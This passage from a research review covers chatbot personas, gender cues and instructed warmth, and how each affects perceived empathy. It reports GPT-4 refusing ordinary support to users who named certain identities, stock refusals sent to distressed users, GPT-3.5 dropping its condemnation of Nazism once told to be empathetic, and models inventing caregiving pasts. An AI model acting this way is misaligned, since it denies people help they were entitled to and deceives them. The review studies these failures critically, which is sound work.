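They also argue that some kinds of support depend more on real experience than others do. A model can write "that sounds overwhelming" without having lived through anything, but it can't vouch for a care home or show that people survive this kind of grief. They suggest that chatbots could instead pass on real caregivers' stories, with consent and a clear source, or direct people to a human peer when they need someone with experience. This division seems right to me, though only caregivers can say how much they would miss the invented stories.

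### Personas in synthetic support conversations

A model can invent a past even when nobody gives it a persona. In *From Personas to Talks*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) had three models continue existing emotional-support conversations, writing both the person seeking help and the supporter. Each model wrote one version with a persona for the seeker, made up of scores for personality and communication style, and one without.

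With these scores, the supporter talked less about its own experiences. This self-disclosure fell from 10.6% to 2.6% of the supporter's moves in GPT-4o mini's dialogues, from 14.0% to 2.2% in Claude 3.5 Haiku's and from 9.9% to 7.7% in Llama-3.1-8B's. Questions rose from 16.5% to 27.2% for GPT-4o mini and from 27.3% to 33.1% for Claude, but hardly changed for Llama. Reassurance rose for all three models.

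When the models were given more information about the seeker, the supporters they wrote talked less about themselves. Perhaps the supporters had more to ask about. But each model wrote both sides of the conversation with all the information available, so the seeker's lines may have changed too, which would change the supporter's answers. The supporter is also a fictional character, so its invented memories deceive nobody. They could become a problem if a developer used the dialogues to train a chatbot, which is one of the main reasons for generating such data.

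Ten students compared 50 pairs of dialogues. They preferred the version with a persona 39% of the time and the version without one 34% of the time, and called the rest ties. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that personas improve the conversations. But even if every student judged every pair, the persona version would lead by about 195 votes to 170, which could easily be due to chance.

### Replies scored with and without a persona

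*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to isolating the effect of the model's own persona. The researchers gave three small open models 200 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Each prompt began with either a persona, such as "You are a cynical person", or the baseline "You are a person", which controls for the effect of adding a sentence. An automatic scorer graded each reply from 0 to 2 on each of the three parts of the scheme by Ashish Sharma and colleagues. This table shows how the average score for emotional reactions (warmth and concern) changed.

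| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic person | +0.175 | +0.095 | +0.155 |
| Cynical person | −0.550 | −0.735 | −0.385 |
| Female | +0.030 | −0.055 | −0.030 |
| Male | −0.070 | −0.280 | −0.165 |
| Psychotherapist | −0.080 | −0.035 | −0.120 |
| Engineer | −0.175 | −0.270 | −0.125 |

The models were much easier to make colder than warmer. The female persona scored higher than the male one in all three models, as the stereotype would predict, but it scored about the same as "a person". Nearly all the gap came from the male persona lowering the score. The gender experiment by Dai and colleagues showed a similar pattern.

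The smallest shifts in the table may be noise. For a Black persona on Llama, Ha and colleagues estimated a change of −0.105, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to −0.03. If the other intervals are about as wide, a change of 0.03 or 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. Each persona was also run only once.

A plain instruction raised the emotional reactions score more than the empathetic persona did. Adding "Respond empathetically to the seeker" to a prompt with no other instruction raised it by 0.22 to 0.32 points, roughly twice the persona's effect, although the two comparisons have different baselines. The difference was even greater for explorations, the score for asking questions. No persona changed that score by more than 0.11 points, while an instruction that included asking one open-ended question raised it from almost zero to between 1.2 and 1.7. For a developer who wants a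 chatbot to ask questions, a direct instruction will probably work better than a persona.

The strangest result was for interpretations, the score for showing understanding. The Black persona raised this score by 0.48 points in Llama but barely changed it in Qwen (−0.06) or Mistral (+0.05). The scorer nearly always gave 0 or 2, so the share of Llama's replies that got the top mark rose by roughly 25 percentage points.

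One possible reason is that the scheme gives top marks for describing similar experiences of one's own, so a persona that led Llama to invent such experiences would make it look more understanding. Ha and colleagues don't report whether this happened, but the scheme is still a problem for comparing personas because it can give high scores to the false claims that worry Goel and colleagues.

Ha and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. For each of the scheme's three parts, they found the direction in the activations that separated higher-scoring replies from lower-scoring ones. Only about 3% of the average change that a persona caused, measured by squared size, lay along these three directions. Three random directions would capture less than 0.1%, but most of the change still seems to be something else. It could be style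 or associations with a social group, and the study doesn't establish which.

### A gendered author and the tone of its text

The effect of gender was smaller still in another study. *Identity by Design?* (Rampazzo, Ghanbari Haez and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models play a psychologist who was female, male, non-binary or of unstated gender. In this role, the models wrote personality profiles for a team of AI agents, such as a project manager and various experts. A program scored the emotional tone of each of the 42,045 profiles from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

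Profiles of project managers averaged 0.147 with a female psychologist and 0.139 with a male one. For the experts, the averages were 0.117 and 0.115. Qwen3-8B's profiles averaged 0.048 and Llama 3.3 70B's averaged 0.168, so the choice of model could matter about 15 times as much as the largest of these gender differences.

Rampazzo and colleagues conclude that the psychologist's gender significantly influences tone, but the significance tests they report compare models, roles and the psychological theories behind the profiles, not the gender settings. The difference in tone between the gender settings fits the stereotype that women are warmer, but at 0.008 it is too small for a reader to notice. The tone of a project manager's profile is also a poor guide to the tone of a reply to someone in distress, and tone is separate from the gender that readers perceive in a model's writing.

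### Uneven empathy in older models

Earlier work focused more on who receives the empathy. In *The Illusion of Empathy?*, Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages from users with 65 different identities, including religions, disabilities and hateful ideologies. They sent each message with and without an instruction that began "You are an empathetic chatbot".

In one message, the user had health problems and worried about how people would treat them. Given the empathetic instruction, GPT-4 told users who called themselves neurodivergent, depressed, fat or Confederate that it was unable to help and that they should talk to someone else. A neurotypical user got 222 words of advice with six practical steps. The study collected only one reply for each combination of model, message, identity and instruction, so any single refusal might have been due to chance.

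A prompt meant to change a model's warmth can also change its judgement. When a self-described Nazi wrote that life seemed pointless, GPT-3.5 normally offered some understanding and condemned Nazism. With the instruction to be empathetic, it offered sympathy and didn't mention the Nazism. Cuadra and colleagues found that both models often overlooked hateful ideologies in this way. Both are now several generations old, and current models may behave differently.

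### What the scores reward

Cuadra and colleagues also used the automatic scorer by Sharma and colleagues to compare the two models with human commenters on three Reddit posts. Both models scored close to the maximum of 2 for emotional reactions even without the empathetic instruction, so the instruction could barely raise that score.

Those high scores were easy to get. About 89% of the models' replies contained the words "I'm sorry", and every one of these got full marks for emotional reactions. They included 51 identical replies from GPT-4 to a young man who saw no point in his life. The reply consisted of an apology, a statement that it couldn't help and a suggestion that he talk to someone who could. GPT-4's replies to him averaged 1.95 out of 6 across the three parts of the scheme, while the human comments averaged 1.67. The scheme is missing something if it ranks a stock refusal above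 comments from people who tried to answer him.

The low scores are doubtful too. The models scored close to zero for interpretations, and Cuadra and colleagues concluded that the models' empathy was hollow. But Ha and colleagues had both their automatic scorer and a newer model, GPT-5-mini, grade the same replies using the same scheme. For interpretations, the scorer gave the three models' ordinary replies averages of 0.16 to 0.46, while GPT-5-mini gave them 1.75 to 1.88, close to the top of the scale. GPT-5-mini didn't grade the replies in the older study, but it might well have scored those higher too.

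The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human raters tend to rate longer replies as more empathic, whatever the replies contain. A persona that makes a model write longer replies could therefore make it seem more empathic, so a fair comparison needs replies of similar length.

The text alone is enough to tell whether a reply asks a question, refuses to help or claims a caregiving past. A language model's claim to have cared for its mother is false regardless of who reads it. Whether a reply makes someone feel understood also depends on that person. *EMPA* (2026), a method for evaluating supportive replies, includes a test of whether its scores take this into account. In 251 pairs, the conversation and the reply stay the same and only the description of the simulated user changes, for example to someone who dislikes analysis and jargon. The two scores in each pair should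 differ.

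## Experiments with users on chatbot gender

When Ha and colleagues scored replies for emotional reactions, a female persona did about as well as "a person". But users might notice things that automatic scoring misses, or react differently to the same words if they think of the speaker as a woman. Good evidence now shows that people can notice a gender prompt in conversation, although it is much less clear whether the prompt changes how much empathy they perceive.

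### Whether people notice a gender prompt

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, had 1,060 US adults each hold five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, producing 5,264 usable chats. The system prompt gave the model a number from 0, defined as "very masculine-coded language", to 6, "very feminine-coded language", which varied at random from chat to chat. The model had no name and could not use emojis or reveal a gender, so participants had to judge from the conversation. They knew they were talking to an AI. After each chat, they rated the AI on the same seven-level scale.

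| Style in the prompt | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Very masculine (0) | 1.76 |
| Moderately masculine (1) | 1.98 |
| Slightly masculine (2) | 2.27 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine (3) | 2.73 |
| Slightly feminine (4) | 3.52 |
| Moderately feminine (5) | 3.88 |
| Very feminine (6) | 4.27 |

The average rating rose at every step, and the difference between the two extremes is large (Cohen's *d* of about 1.7, calculated from the study's averages and standard deviations). But the averages spanned only 2.5 of the scale's six points. On average, participants rated chats with the "very feminine" prompt as a little more than slightly feminine.

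Some of this compression towards the midpoint is unavoidable, because errors in a rating at the end of a scale can only move it towards the middle. Participants also disagreed. At least half of the "very feminine" chats got a 5 or a 6, so many of the others must have been rated much lower to bring the average down to 4.27. Fadaei and colleagues add that some participants seemed reluctant to judge by stereotypes, which would also pull ratings towards the middle.

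The "slightly" masculine and "slightly" feminine prompts each moved the average about half as far from the "neither" prompt's average as the corresponding "very" prompts did. Going from "moderately" to "very" masculine changed the average by only 0.22 points.

The "neither" prompt averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. With a standard error of 0.05, this lean is unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't show how masculine the models sound by default, because the prompt asked for neutral language.

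Compared with the "neither" prompt, the "very feminine" prompt moved ratings by 1.54 points and the "very masculine" prompt moved them by 0.97. Ha and colleagues found that the male persona lowered scores for emotional reactions, while the female persona barely changed them. The two studies used different models and instructions, so the comparison is loose, but it raises the possibility that a prompt can make a chatbot sound much more feminine without making its replies more empathic.

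Two features of the experiment probably made gender easier to notice than it would be in ordinary use. First, the prompt was closer to a style instruction than to a persona. It told the model that the number should shape its tone and wording, whereas "You are a woman" leaves open whether gender should affect the writing. Second, the participants knew they were judging gender, while someone asking a chatbot about a horrible manager has no reason to look for clues to it.

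### Warm to some users, infantilising to others

With feminine prompts, the models wrote longer replies, added "aww" and "oooh", and called participants "sweetie" or "darling". Some participants found this warm or cheerful, and others found it annoying or infantilising. With masculine prompts, the models wrote shorter, more direct replies, which participants described as logical and to the point, but also as blunt or rude.

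These descriptions show that a style can come across as feminine without being welcome, but they come from a selection of transcripts and comments, so they can't be used to estimate how common each reaction was. Someone who has just been humiliated at work may be comforted by "oh sweetie" or may feel humiliated again, and an average rating could hide both reactions.

The models also portrayed masculinity and femininity differently. One participant described a "very masculine" Mistral partner as a "gym bro", and another compared a "moderately feminine" Claude partner to a teenage girl. GPT-5.5 seemed to exaggerate less in the transcripts. It was generally rated the least masculine of the three models under masculine prompts, while Mistral was rated the most feminine under feminine ones. The same instruction therefore produces a different character in each model, so results from one may not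 carry over to the others.

The topic also affected perceived gender, mainly with masculine prompts. Chats about sports seemed the most masculine, followed by commuting and then relationships. Some participants relied more on the topic than on the style to judge gender. One rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts made it sound like her husband or brother. Another treated football as a masculine cue, then remembered that she, a woman, had watched a game the day before.

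The experiment by Fadaei and colleagues shows that people can notice a gendered style in a chatbot. It doesn't show whether that style makes them feel better understood, because participants weren't asked to rate empathy and most of the chats weren't about personal problems. A chatbot that comforts people may seem fairly feminine whatever its persona, since conversations about relationships already sound less masculine.

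### The male default and emotional support

People also attribute gender to chatbots that have no gender prompt. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports five studies, with 1,552 participants in total, in which people tended to think of ChatGPT as male. In the first study, participants watched a one-minute video of ChatGPT doing a task such as explaining evolution or helping with code. Of those who had to choose between male and female, 75% chose male.

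That figure overstates the tendency because, as in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, a forced choice turns a slight leaning into a definite answer. When Wong and Kim offered about 100 people a "neutral" option in their second study, 93% chose it, 7% chose male and nobody chose female.

Wong and Kim tested perceptions of ChatGPT's gender indirectly by asking 400 people to give it a human name and only then asking which gender the name suggested. Of the names that people considered male or female, 81% were male. The most popular was Chad, presumably because it sounds like "chat", but after the researchers removed every name starting with "Ch", 78% of the rest were still male.

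Wong and Kim's last study is the most relevant to empathy. They randomly assigned 300 people to watch a video of ChatGPT either summarizing a text or giving a user emotional support, as a therapist might. On an eight-point scale of perceived gender, participants rated the summarizing chatbot an average of 0.37 points to the male side of the midpoint and the supportive one 0.33 points to the female side (*d* = 0.56 for the difference).

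In this experiment, emotional support changed the chatbot's perceived gender, whereas a gender persona is supposed to change perceived empathy. If users in other studies who see a chatbot as more feminine also rate it as more empathic, its supportive replies may have caused both impressions. Only an experiment that assigns the chatbot's gender can show whether gender affects perceived empathy.

### Gender from a label and gender from wording

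Researchers can give a chatbot a gender in two ways. They can show users a name, picture or voice while keeping the wording of the replies the same, so any difference in ratings comes from what users expect of men and women, or from the picture or voice itself. Or they can use a gender prompt, which changes the wording. If users then rate the feminine version as more empathic, the cause could be its longer replies or extra uses of "aww", and users may not have thought about gender at all.

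Commercial chatbots often combine a gendered label with gendered wording, for example by showing users the name Emma and her picture while prompting the model to write as her. To separate the effects, a researcher could generate replies with a masculine and a feminine prompt and show each set under the name Emma to some users and Paul to others. If users rated both sets as more empathetic under the name Emma, the label would be responsible. If they rated the replies from the feminine prompt as more empathetic under both names, the wording would be responsible.

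There seems to be no large experiment of this kind with a current language model. There also seems to be no simpler experiment that varies only a model's gender persona and has people seek support from it and then rate its empathy. Jung and Bozzon's *Are Female Chatbots More Empathic?* discusses the question as a design problem but does not test it. It cites studies in which people perceived feminine chatbots as warmer than masculine or androgynous ones, but those findings are about warmth rather than empathy.

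*Why Female Virtual Conversational Agents Exhibit Greater Social Presence* (2025) reports two studies of how an agent's gender affects social presence, the sense of being in contact with another social being. One study used avatars and the other used chatbots, both in the context of companies talking to their customers. The paper divides warmth into sociability (being friendly and likable) and morality (being honest and well-meaning). Both studies found an indirect effect of female gender on social presence through sociability, but none through morality.

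The indirect effect has two links, since people saw the female agent as more sociable, and people who saw an agent as more sociable also felt more social presence. Random assignment can establish that the first link is causal, but the second is a correlation between two opinions of the same agent, so a general liking for the agent could produce both opinions. Even if both links are causal, the result only partly supports the idea that a female chatbot seems more empathic, because perceived empathy includes the judgement that the speaker cares, which seems closer to good intentions than to friendliness.

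Some people expect a female agent to be more caring, even before it has written anything. In *Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App*, a trial with 209 college students, participants chose the gender of a virtual agent and explained why. Of the 206 usable answers, 160 mentioned trust or feeling comfortable talking to a particular gender about mental health, and 89 mentioned being able to relate to the agent. One student chose a woman because she associated women with "a more nurturing nature". Because the students chose the gender themselves, their later opinions of the agent don't isolate the effect of its gender, as people may well be happier with an agent of the gender they prefer.

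Voice creates a further difficulty because it conveys much else about the speaker besides gender. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026) played 388 people synthetic voices cloned from four speakers, an introvert and an extravert of each gender. Each listener heard two voices of the same gender. Listeners could tell the extravert from the introvert when the voices were female, but not consistently when they were male.

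People may read personality more easily in women's voices, but there was only one voice for each combination, so the result could instead reflect the accents or speaking styles of those four people. The two men were actually further apart on the personality questionnaire (1 and 7 on a seven-point scale) than the two women (2.35 and 7). A study of empathy that compared one female voice with one male voice would have the same problem, and would need several voices of each gender to show that gender was the cause.

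### How a gender label changes behaviour

The clearest evidence that a gender label can matter comes from an experiment without conversation. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in the UK play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperating partner got 100. Defecting can therefore be greedy, if the player expects the partner to cooperate, or defensive, if the player expects defection.

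A label on each screen described the partner as a human or an AI bot and gave the partner's gender. Participants played once with each combination. A computer chose all the partners' moves at random, so the partners differed only in their labels. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Partner's gender label | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
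| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

People cooperated with a bot labelled female about 15 percentage points more often than with one labelled male, compared with a gap of 23 points for human partners. Women cooperated with the female bot 61% of the time and with the male bot 44% of the time. For men, the rates were 48% and 36%.

Bazazi and colleagues also asked participants what they expected each partner to do. When people defected against a partner labelled male, whether human or AI, they had expected him to defect too in 82% of cases. When they defected against a partner labelled female, they had expected her to cooperate in 49% of cases and defected anyway to take the larger reward. Multiplied by how often people defected, these figures imply that people exploited a partner they expected to cooperate in about 20% of all games with female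 partners and 11% of those with male ones. People seem to have expected the female partners to be nicer, and some took advantage of it.

The design may have exaggerated these effects. Participants saw the labels change from round to round, which drew attention to gender, and they had nothing else to judge the bots by. They had also read an odd explanation that each bot, at the end of its training, had to identify with a gender based on its experience of the game. In a real conversation, users soon learn much more about what a chatbot is like from its replies.

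Applied to empathy, the result suggests that a female label could lead users to expect kindness, though not necessarily to perceive more of it. The expectation might make an ordinary reply seem kinder, but it might also make a blunt reply more disappointing from Emma than from Paul.

### The user's own gender

People can also differ in how much empathy they perceive in the same chatbot. In *TANDE*, Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026) had 36 people aged 18 to 25 talk to a female avatar about stressful events in their lives. GPT-4o mini, instructed to be warm and non-judgemental, wrote the avatar's replies, and a program estimated the user's emotions from a webcam. Each person had three conversations; in one the avatar nodded as they spoke, in another it also said "mhm", and in the third it did neither. After each conversation, they completed the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale and a questionnaire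 about rapport.

The nods and the "mhm" made no significant difference to either score, but the 19 women rated the avatar higher than the 16 men did on both empathy (p = 0.007) and rapport (p = 0.026). Converting the test results to Cohen's *d* gives about 0.97 for empathy and 0.79 for rapport, both large. With so few people, though, the estimates are very uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the empathy figure is 0.3 to 1.7.

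Several things could explain the gap. Women may rate chatbots as more empathetic in general, or they may have responded better to this avatar because it was female. Gedeus and colleagues suggest that men might have liked a male version more. Women may also have told the avatar more about their feelings, which would have given the model more to respond to. Each participant had a different conversation, and the researchers do not report comparing the replies that women and men received.

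Testing whether people prefer an avatar of their own gender would also require a male avatar. *An Exploratory Study of the Potential of Online Counseling for University Students* used avatars that human counsellors operated. It found no clear influence on the conversation when the student's gender matched the one suggested by the avatar's appearance, voice or speech style. This is slight evidence against the matching explanation, though an avatar's gender may matter less when a skilled counsellor operates it than when a chatbot does.

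Users' gender also affected the ratings in the study by Fadaei and colleagues. Women and men agreed fairly well about the most masculine and most feminine chats, but women rated the models in the chats in between as slightly more masculine than men did. The difference for the "neither" prompt was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047) and was one of many possible comparisons, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

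Differences between users can easily distort a small experiment on gender personas. Suppose women rate every chatbot's empathy one standard deviation higher than men do, roughly as in the avatar study. If women make up 60% of the female persona's users but only 40% of the male persona's, the female persona will score about 0.2 standard deviations higher even if the persona has no effect. That difference is as large as many plausible persona effects. Researchers can avoid the problem by splitting women and men equally between the personas, or by having every participant talk to both.

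Simpler instructions may also affect perceived empathy more than gender does. A gender prompt barely changed GPT-4o's ratings of its own empathy in Roshanaei and colleagues' study, whereas users in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment perceived much more affective empathy when the chatbot was told to be warm.

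## Experiments with users on instructed warmth and empathy

Kadambi and colleagues told a chatbot to be warm without giving it a gender, job or past. Its system prompt described it as a large language model and set how much warmth it should show. A direct instruction to be warm is a useful benchmark for personas, because a persona such as "You are a woman" may or may not produce kinder wording. If the direct instruction adds half a point to users' ratings, the persona will probably add less.

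### Warmth and empathy at three levels

The 115 participants, whose average age was 21, exchanged messages with Google's Gemini 2.0 on one assigned topic: biology, 19th-century American history, healthy living or relationships. The prompt varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for 58 participants, and its affective and cognitive empathy for the other 57. Each quality had a minimal, medium and maximal level, giving nine combinations per group. Participants had two exchanges with each combination, 18 in all, and rated the chatbot after every second exchange. On scales from 1 to 7, they judged how far the AI had shared their feelings (affective empathy) and how far it could take their perspective or understand their intent (cognitive empathy).

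This table shows how much the average ratings rose when the instruction went from minimal to maximal.

| Quality in the prompt | Perceived affective empathy | Perceived cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.68 | +1.33 |
| Competence | +0.45 | +1.02 |
| Affective empathy | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Cognitive empathy | no significant change | +0.31 |

The 1.68 points for warmth are a large effect. Judging by the study's standard errors, a participant's ratings typically strayed about 1.2 points from what the prompt and that person's general generosity would predict, which gives Cohen's *d* of about 1.3. (The values of *d* that Kadambi and colleagues report for other outcomes look much smaller, such as 0.40 for a rise of 1.31 points in human-likeness. They match a different formula, which divides the test statistic by the square root of its degrees of freedom.)

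Most of the gain in perceived empathy came from going from minimal to medium warmth, which raised perceived affective empathy by 1.11 points. Going from medium to maximal warmth added only 0.57 points and made no significant difference to perceived cognitive empathy. A developer whose chatbot is already moderately warm can therefore expect about a third of the full effect on affective empathy.

Asking for warmth raised perceived affective empathy nearly twice as much as asking for affective empathy did. However, the two groups contained different people, and "minimal" may not have meant the same thing in both. A chatbot with minimal warmth is unfriendly, but one with minimal affective empathy may just be matter-of-fact, particularly because the empathy prompt also told the model to answer the user's question properly at every level of empathy. Participants also don't seem to have distinguished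 the two qualities very well, since the instruction to show affective empathy raised their ratings of the chatbot's warmth by 1.31 points, more than it raised their ratings of affective empathy.

Competence also made the chatbot seem more empathic. Nearly all of the effect came from raising competence from minimal to medium, which increased perceived affective empathy by 0.56 points and perceived cognitive empathy by 1.05. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised perceived cognitive empathy about three times as much as the instruction to show cognitive empathy did. This makes sense, because a muddled answer is good evidence that the chatbot hasn't understood. Someone who asks how to talk to a friend who keeps cancelling plans, and gets a vague reply about the value of friendship, is unlikely to feel understood even if the reply is kind. The result could also be a halo effect, in which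 people who like a chatbot rate it higher on everything. In either case, a persona that made the model less capable could also make it seem less empathic.

Showing understanding (cognitive empathy) could partly make up for showing little emotion (affective empathy). When the prompt asked for minimal affective empathy, raising cognitive empathy from minimal to medium increased perceived affective empathy by 0.74 points. The same increase made no significant difference when the chatbot was already showing more emotion.

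Kadambi and colleagues also suggest that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, perhaps because it came across as superficial. Their test doesn't support this very well, since the effect of warmth on human-likeness did not depend significantly on competence (*p* = 0.154).

Two features of the design affect how far the results apply elsewhere. Each participant used both the coldest and the warmest chatbots in the same session, which makes the contrast much easier to notice than it would be for someone who uses only one. The choice of topics made it harder to notice, because more than half of the people in the warmth group discussed biology or history, which gave the chatbot no user emotions to share. In that group, perceived affective empathy averaged 2.31 for those topics and 3.31 for healthy living and relationships, a gap more than half as large as the one between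 the coldest and warmest chatbots.

### An empathy prompt in everyday use

In a study by Suh and colleagues, employees used a chatbot for about four weeks to get help with their own tasks and problems. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four chatbots without saying which. One was GPT-4 with no system prompt. Another was the same GPT-4 with a system prompt that encouraged empathy and included questions for the model to reflect on. The other two were Llama 2 and a version of GPT-3.5 that tracked what the user wanted and what it should remember.

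After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of empathy, such as recognising their emotions and showing interest in their experiences. Averaged across the seven, plain GPT-4 scored 0.35 points lower than GPT-4 with the empathy prompt (*p* = 0.015). GPT-3.5 scored 0.41 lower and Llama 2 0.47 lower. The three chatbots without the prompt did not differ significantly from one another, so adding a prompt to GPT-4 seems to have mattered more than choosing between these models.

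A gap of 0.35 points corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.4, estimated from how widely the ratings of the seven aspects varied. That is a respectable effect for a few lines of text, but the estimate is imprecise because each chatbot had only about 27 users. The study also used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

The true benefit could be larger than 0.35, because the statistical model behind that estimate also adjusted for whether the participant had rated any reply in the conversation as poor. If the empathy prompt prevented some poor replies, the estimate leaves out that part of its benefit. Poor replies seemed to matter, since conversations with at least one scored 0.66 points lower, nearly twice the effect of the prompt. They don't explain all of that difference, though, because the same person rated both the replies and the conversation, and an irritable rater would mark down both.

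Participants' comments suggest what an empathy prompt could fix. One participant wrote about their guilt and heartbreak over suing their own sister, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't help and that they should talk to a professional or someone they trusted. The participant didn't object to the recommendation, but said "that's not how you lead". Another found it really helpful that the chatbot acknowledged their anxiety before giving advice. A third felt heard because the chatbot remembered that they sometimes cut their dog's walk short. A developer can prompt a model to acknowledge feelings before giving advice or referring the user elsewhere, and to remember details the user has shared, without inventing an identity for it.

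Suh and colleagues found no significant link between reply length and perceived empathy, and Llama 2, which wrote the longest replies, had the lowest adjusted score. Participants considered empathy relevant to only 46% of the replies. Many of the others were presumably ordinary help with work, where even a good empathy prompt would make little difference.

### A relational style in short conversations

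*Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026) compared three versions of a chatbot. The "relational" version was instructed to be warm, empathetic and human-like, the "non-relational" version was factual and avoided emotional language, and the third kept the chatbot's default style. Each of the 163 Italian participants talked to one version about anything they liked. Participants perceived more empathy in the relational chatbot than in either of the others. They also found it more human-like and felt closer to it.

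Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, a news article on the research, that the conversations lasted eight minutes and that the default chatbot performed very similarly to the factual one. This similarity and the GPT-4 comparison together suggest that an instruction can improve on a model's ordinary manner. But the relational prompt asked for several things at once, so the human-like style may have contributed to the perceived empathy alongside the warmth.

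Telari and colleagues then had 158 people talk to the relational or the non-relational chatbot, which asked them either small-talk questions or more personal ones from an exercise that psychologists use to help strangers become close. The relational style again did better. The personal questions increased closeness only indirectly. People who were asked them revealed more about themselves, those who revealed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

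The last two links are only correlations, as in the studies of social presence, but the result fits the topic differences that Kadambi and colleagues found. A warm style has more effect when the user has said something personal for it to respond to, so a test with impersonal questions may underestimate the same prompt's effect on someone in distress. The participants were mostly young adults and each had a single short conversation, so the study can't show whether the warmth would still seem genuine after a month.

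### How the baseline decides the size of the effect

A prompt's effect is the difference between two versions of a chatbot, so it depends as much on the comparison version as on the prompt. The clearest example is a small test that Becker, Ahrens and colleagues ran for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025) before giving personalities to a robot. They prompted Vicuna, an open model based on Meta's first Llama, to be either an agreeable or a disagreeable art teacher. Agreeableness is a personality trait, so this prompt is closer to a persona than the others in this section.

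Sixty-six people each read one of two chats in which a chatbot had to guess a word someone was thinking of. In one chat, the chatbot was agreeable and asked polite, sensible questions. In the other, it was disagreeable, made snarky comments and showed little interest in the game. On a slider where 0 was neutral, readers rated the agreeable chatbot's empathy at 0.33 on average and the disagreeable one's at −0.22 (*d* ≈ 1.0). They also rated the agreeable chatbot as more intelligent (0.47 compared with 0.25).

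Predictably, the polite chatbot seemed more empathetic than the rude one. Before building this difference into a robot, the researchers used the test to check that people would notice it, and they did. The test doesn't show what agreeableness adds to an ordinary chatbot, because it didn't include one. The 0 on the slider is only the middle of the scale, and a neutral chatbot might also have scored 0.3. Each personality appeared in only one chat, so a particular joke or question could also have affected the result.

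Converting the effects on perceived empathy to Cohen's *d* shows how much the comparison matters.

| Chatbot | Compared with | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal warmth (Kadambi and colleagues) | Minimal warmth | 1.3 |
| Agreeable personality (Becker and colleagues) | Snarky personality | 1.0 |
| Maximal warmth (Kadambi and colleagues) | Medium warmth | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 with an empathy prompt (Suh and colleagues) | GPT-4 without one | 0.4 |

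These are rough calculations from each study's figures. The two values for warmth leave out lasting differences between people, which makes them somewhat larger. Even so, the effects measured against deliberately cold baselines were two to three times as large as those measured against milder ones.

The choice also determines how many participants a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 1.0 between two separate groups, researchers need about 16 people per group. They need about 100 per group for a *d* of 0.4 and about 400 for 0.2, which might be a generous estimate of a gender persona's effect. A small study can therefore detect the difference between a warm prompt and a cold one, but a study of the same size that compares a persona with the default assistant would probably miss a real effect.

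So it matters how warm the default assistant already is, and models' self-descriptions offer one clue. Sophie Körner and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and 70 people the same questionnaires and open questions about their personalities. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, a press release from November 2026, the models described themselves as more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable than the people did. Ten human raters who read the written self-descriptions also tended to score the models higher on every trait examined.

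A model that starts out more agreeable than most people has less room to improve. But a model's description of itself is weak evidence of how it treats others, because models' questionnaire answers have predicted their behaviour poorly in other studies. Users' ratings are better evidence. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had people use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 either with no style instructions or with instructions to be warm and friendly and to use emojis. On a seven-point scale, users rated the warmth of the plain version at 4.78 and the warm version at 5.66.

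That gain of 0.88 points is much closer to the difference in perceived warmth between the medium and maximal levels in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues (1.08 points) than to the difference between minimal and maximal (2.83 points). This suggests that a default assistant is more like the medium chatbot than the minimal one, but the studies used different questions, models and tasks, so the match may be partly luck.

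The Italian experiment doesn't necessarily contradict this, even though its default chatbot did no better than a factual one. A factual chatbot can be polite and attentive without using emotional language, and users may find it reasonably pleasant. The default and factual versions could both have been moderately warm, and the relational one could still have scored higher.

Defaults also change as companies update their models. Alessia Telari told Dolan that many public chatbots have become more relational and human-like over time. If so, a prompt that made a 2023 model seem kinder might add very little to a model that already opens with sympathy. Effects measured against a default therefore go out of date, and if a study doesn't report how the unprompted model scored, readers can't tell whether the prompt did much or the baseline was just unpleasant.

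### Trust, persuasion and wrong answers

A chatbot's warmth affects users' trust in it and how useful they find it, as well as how empathetic it seems. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, participants trusted the maximally warm chatbots 0.60 points more than the minimally warm ones and found them 0.53 points more useful. Competence had much larger effects, at 2.31 points for trust and 3.02 for usefulness. Instructing the chatbot to show affective empathy made participants feel slightly closer to it but did not detectably change their trust in it.

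More trust is a problem when the chatbot is wrong. Yazan and colleagues tested this by giving 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each shown with the chatbot's answer. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. One question asked which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror, and the chatbot answered either bottlenose dolphins, which is correct, or Asian elephants. Participants could question the chatbot further or check its answer anywhere online.

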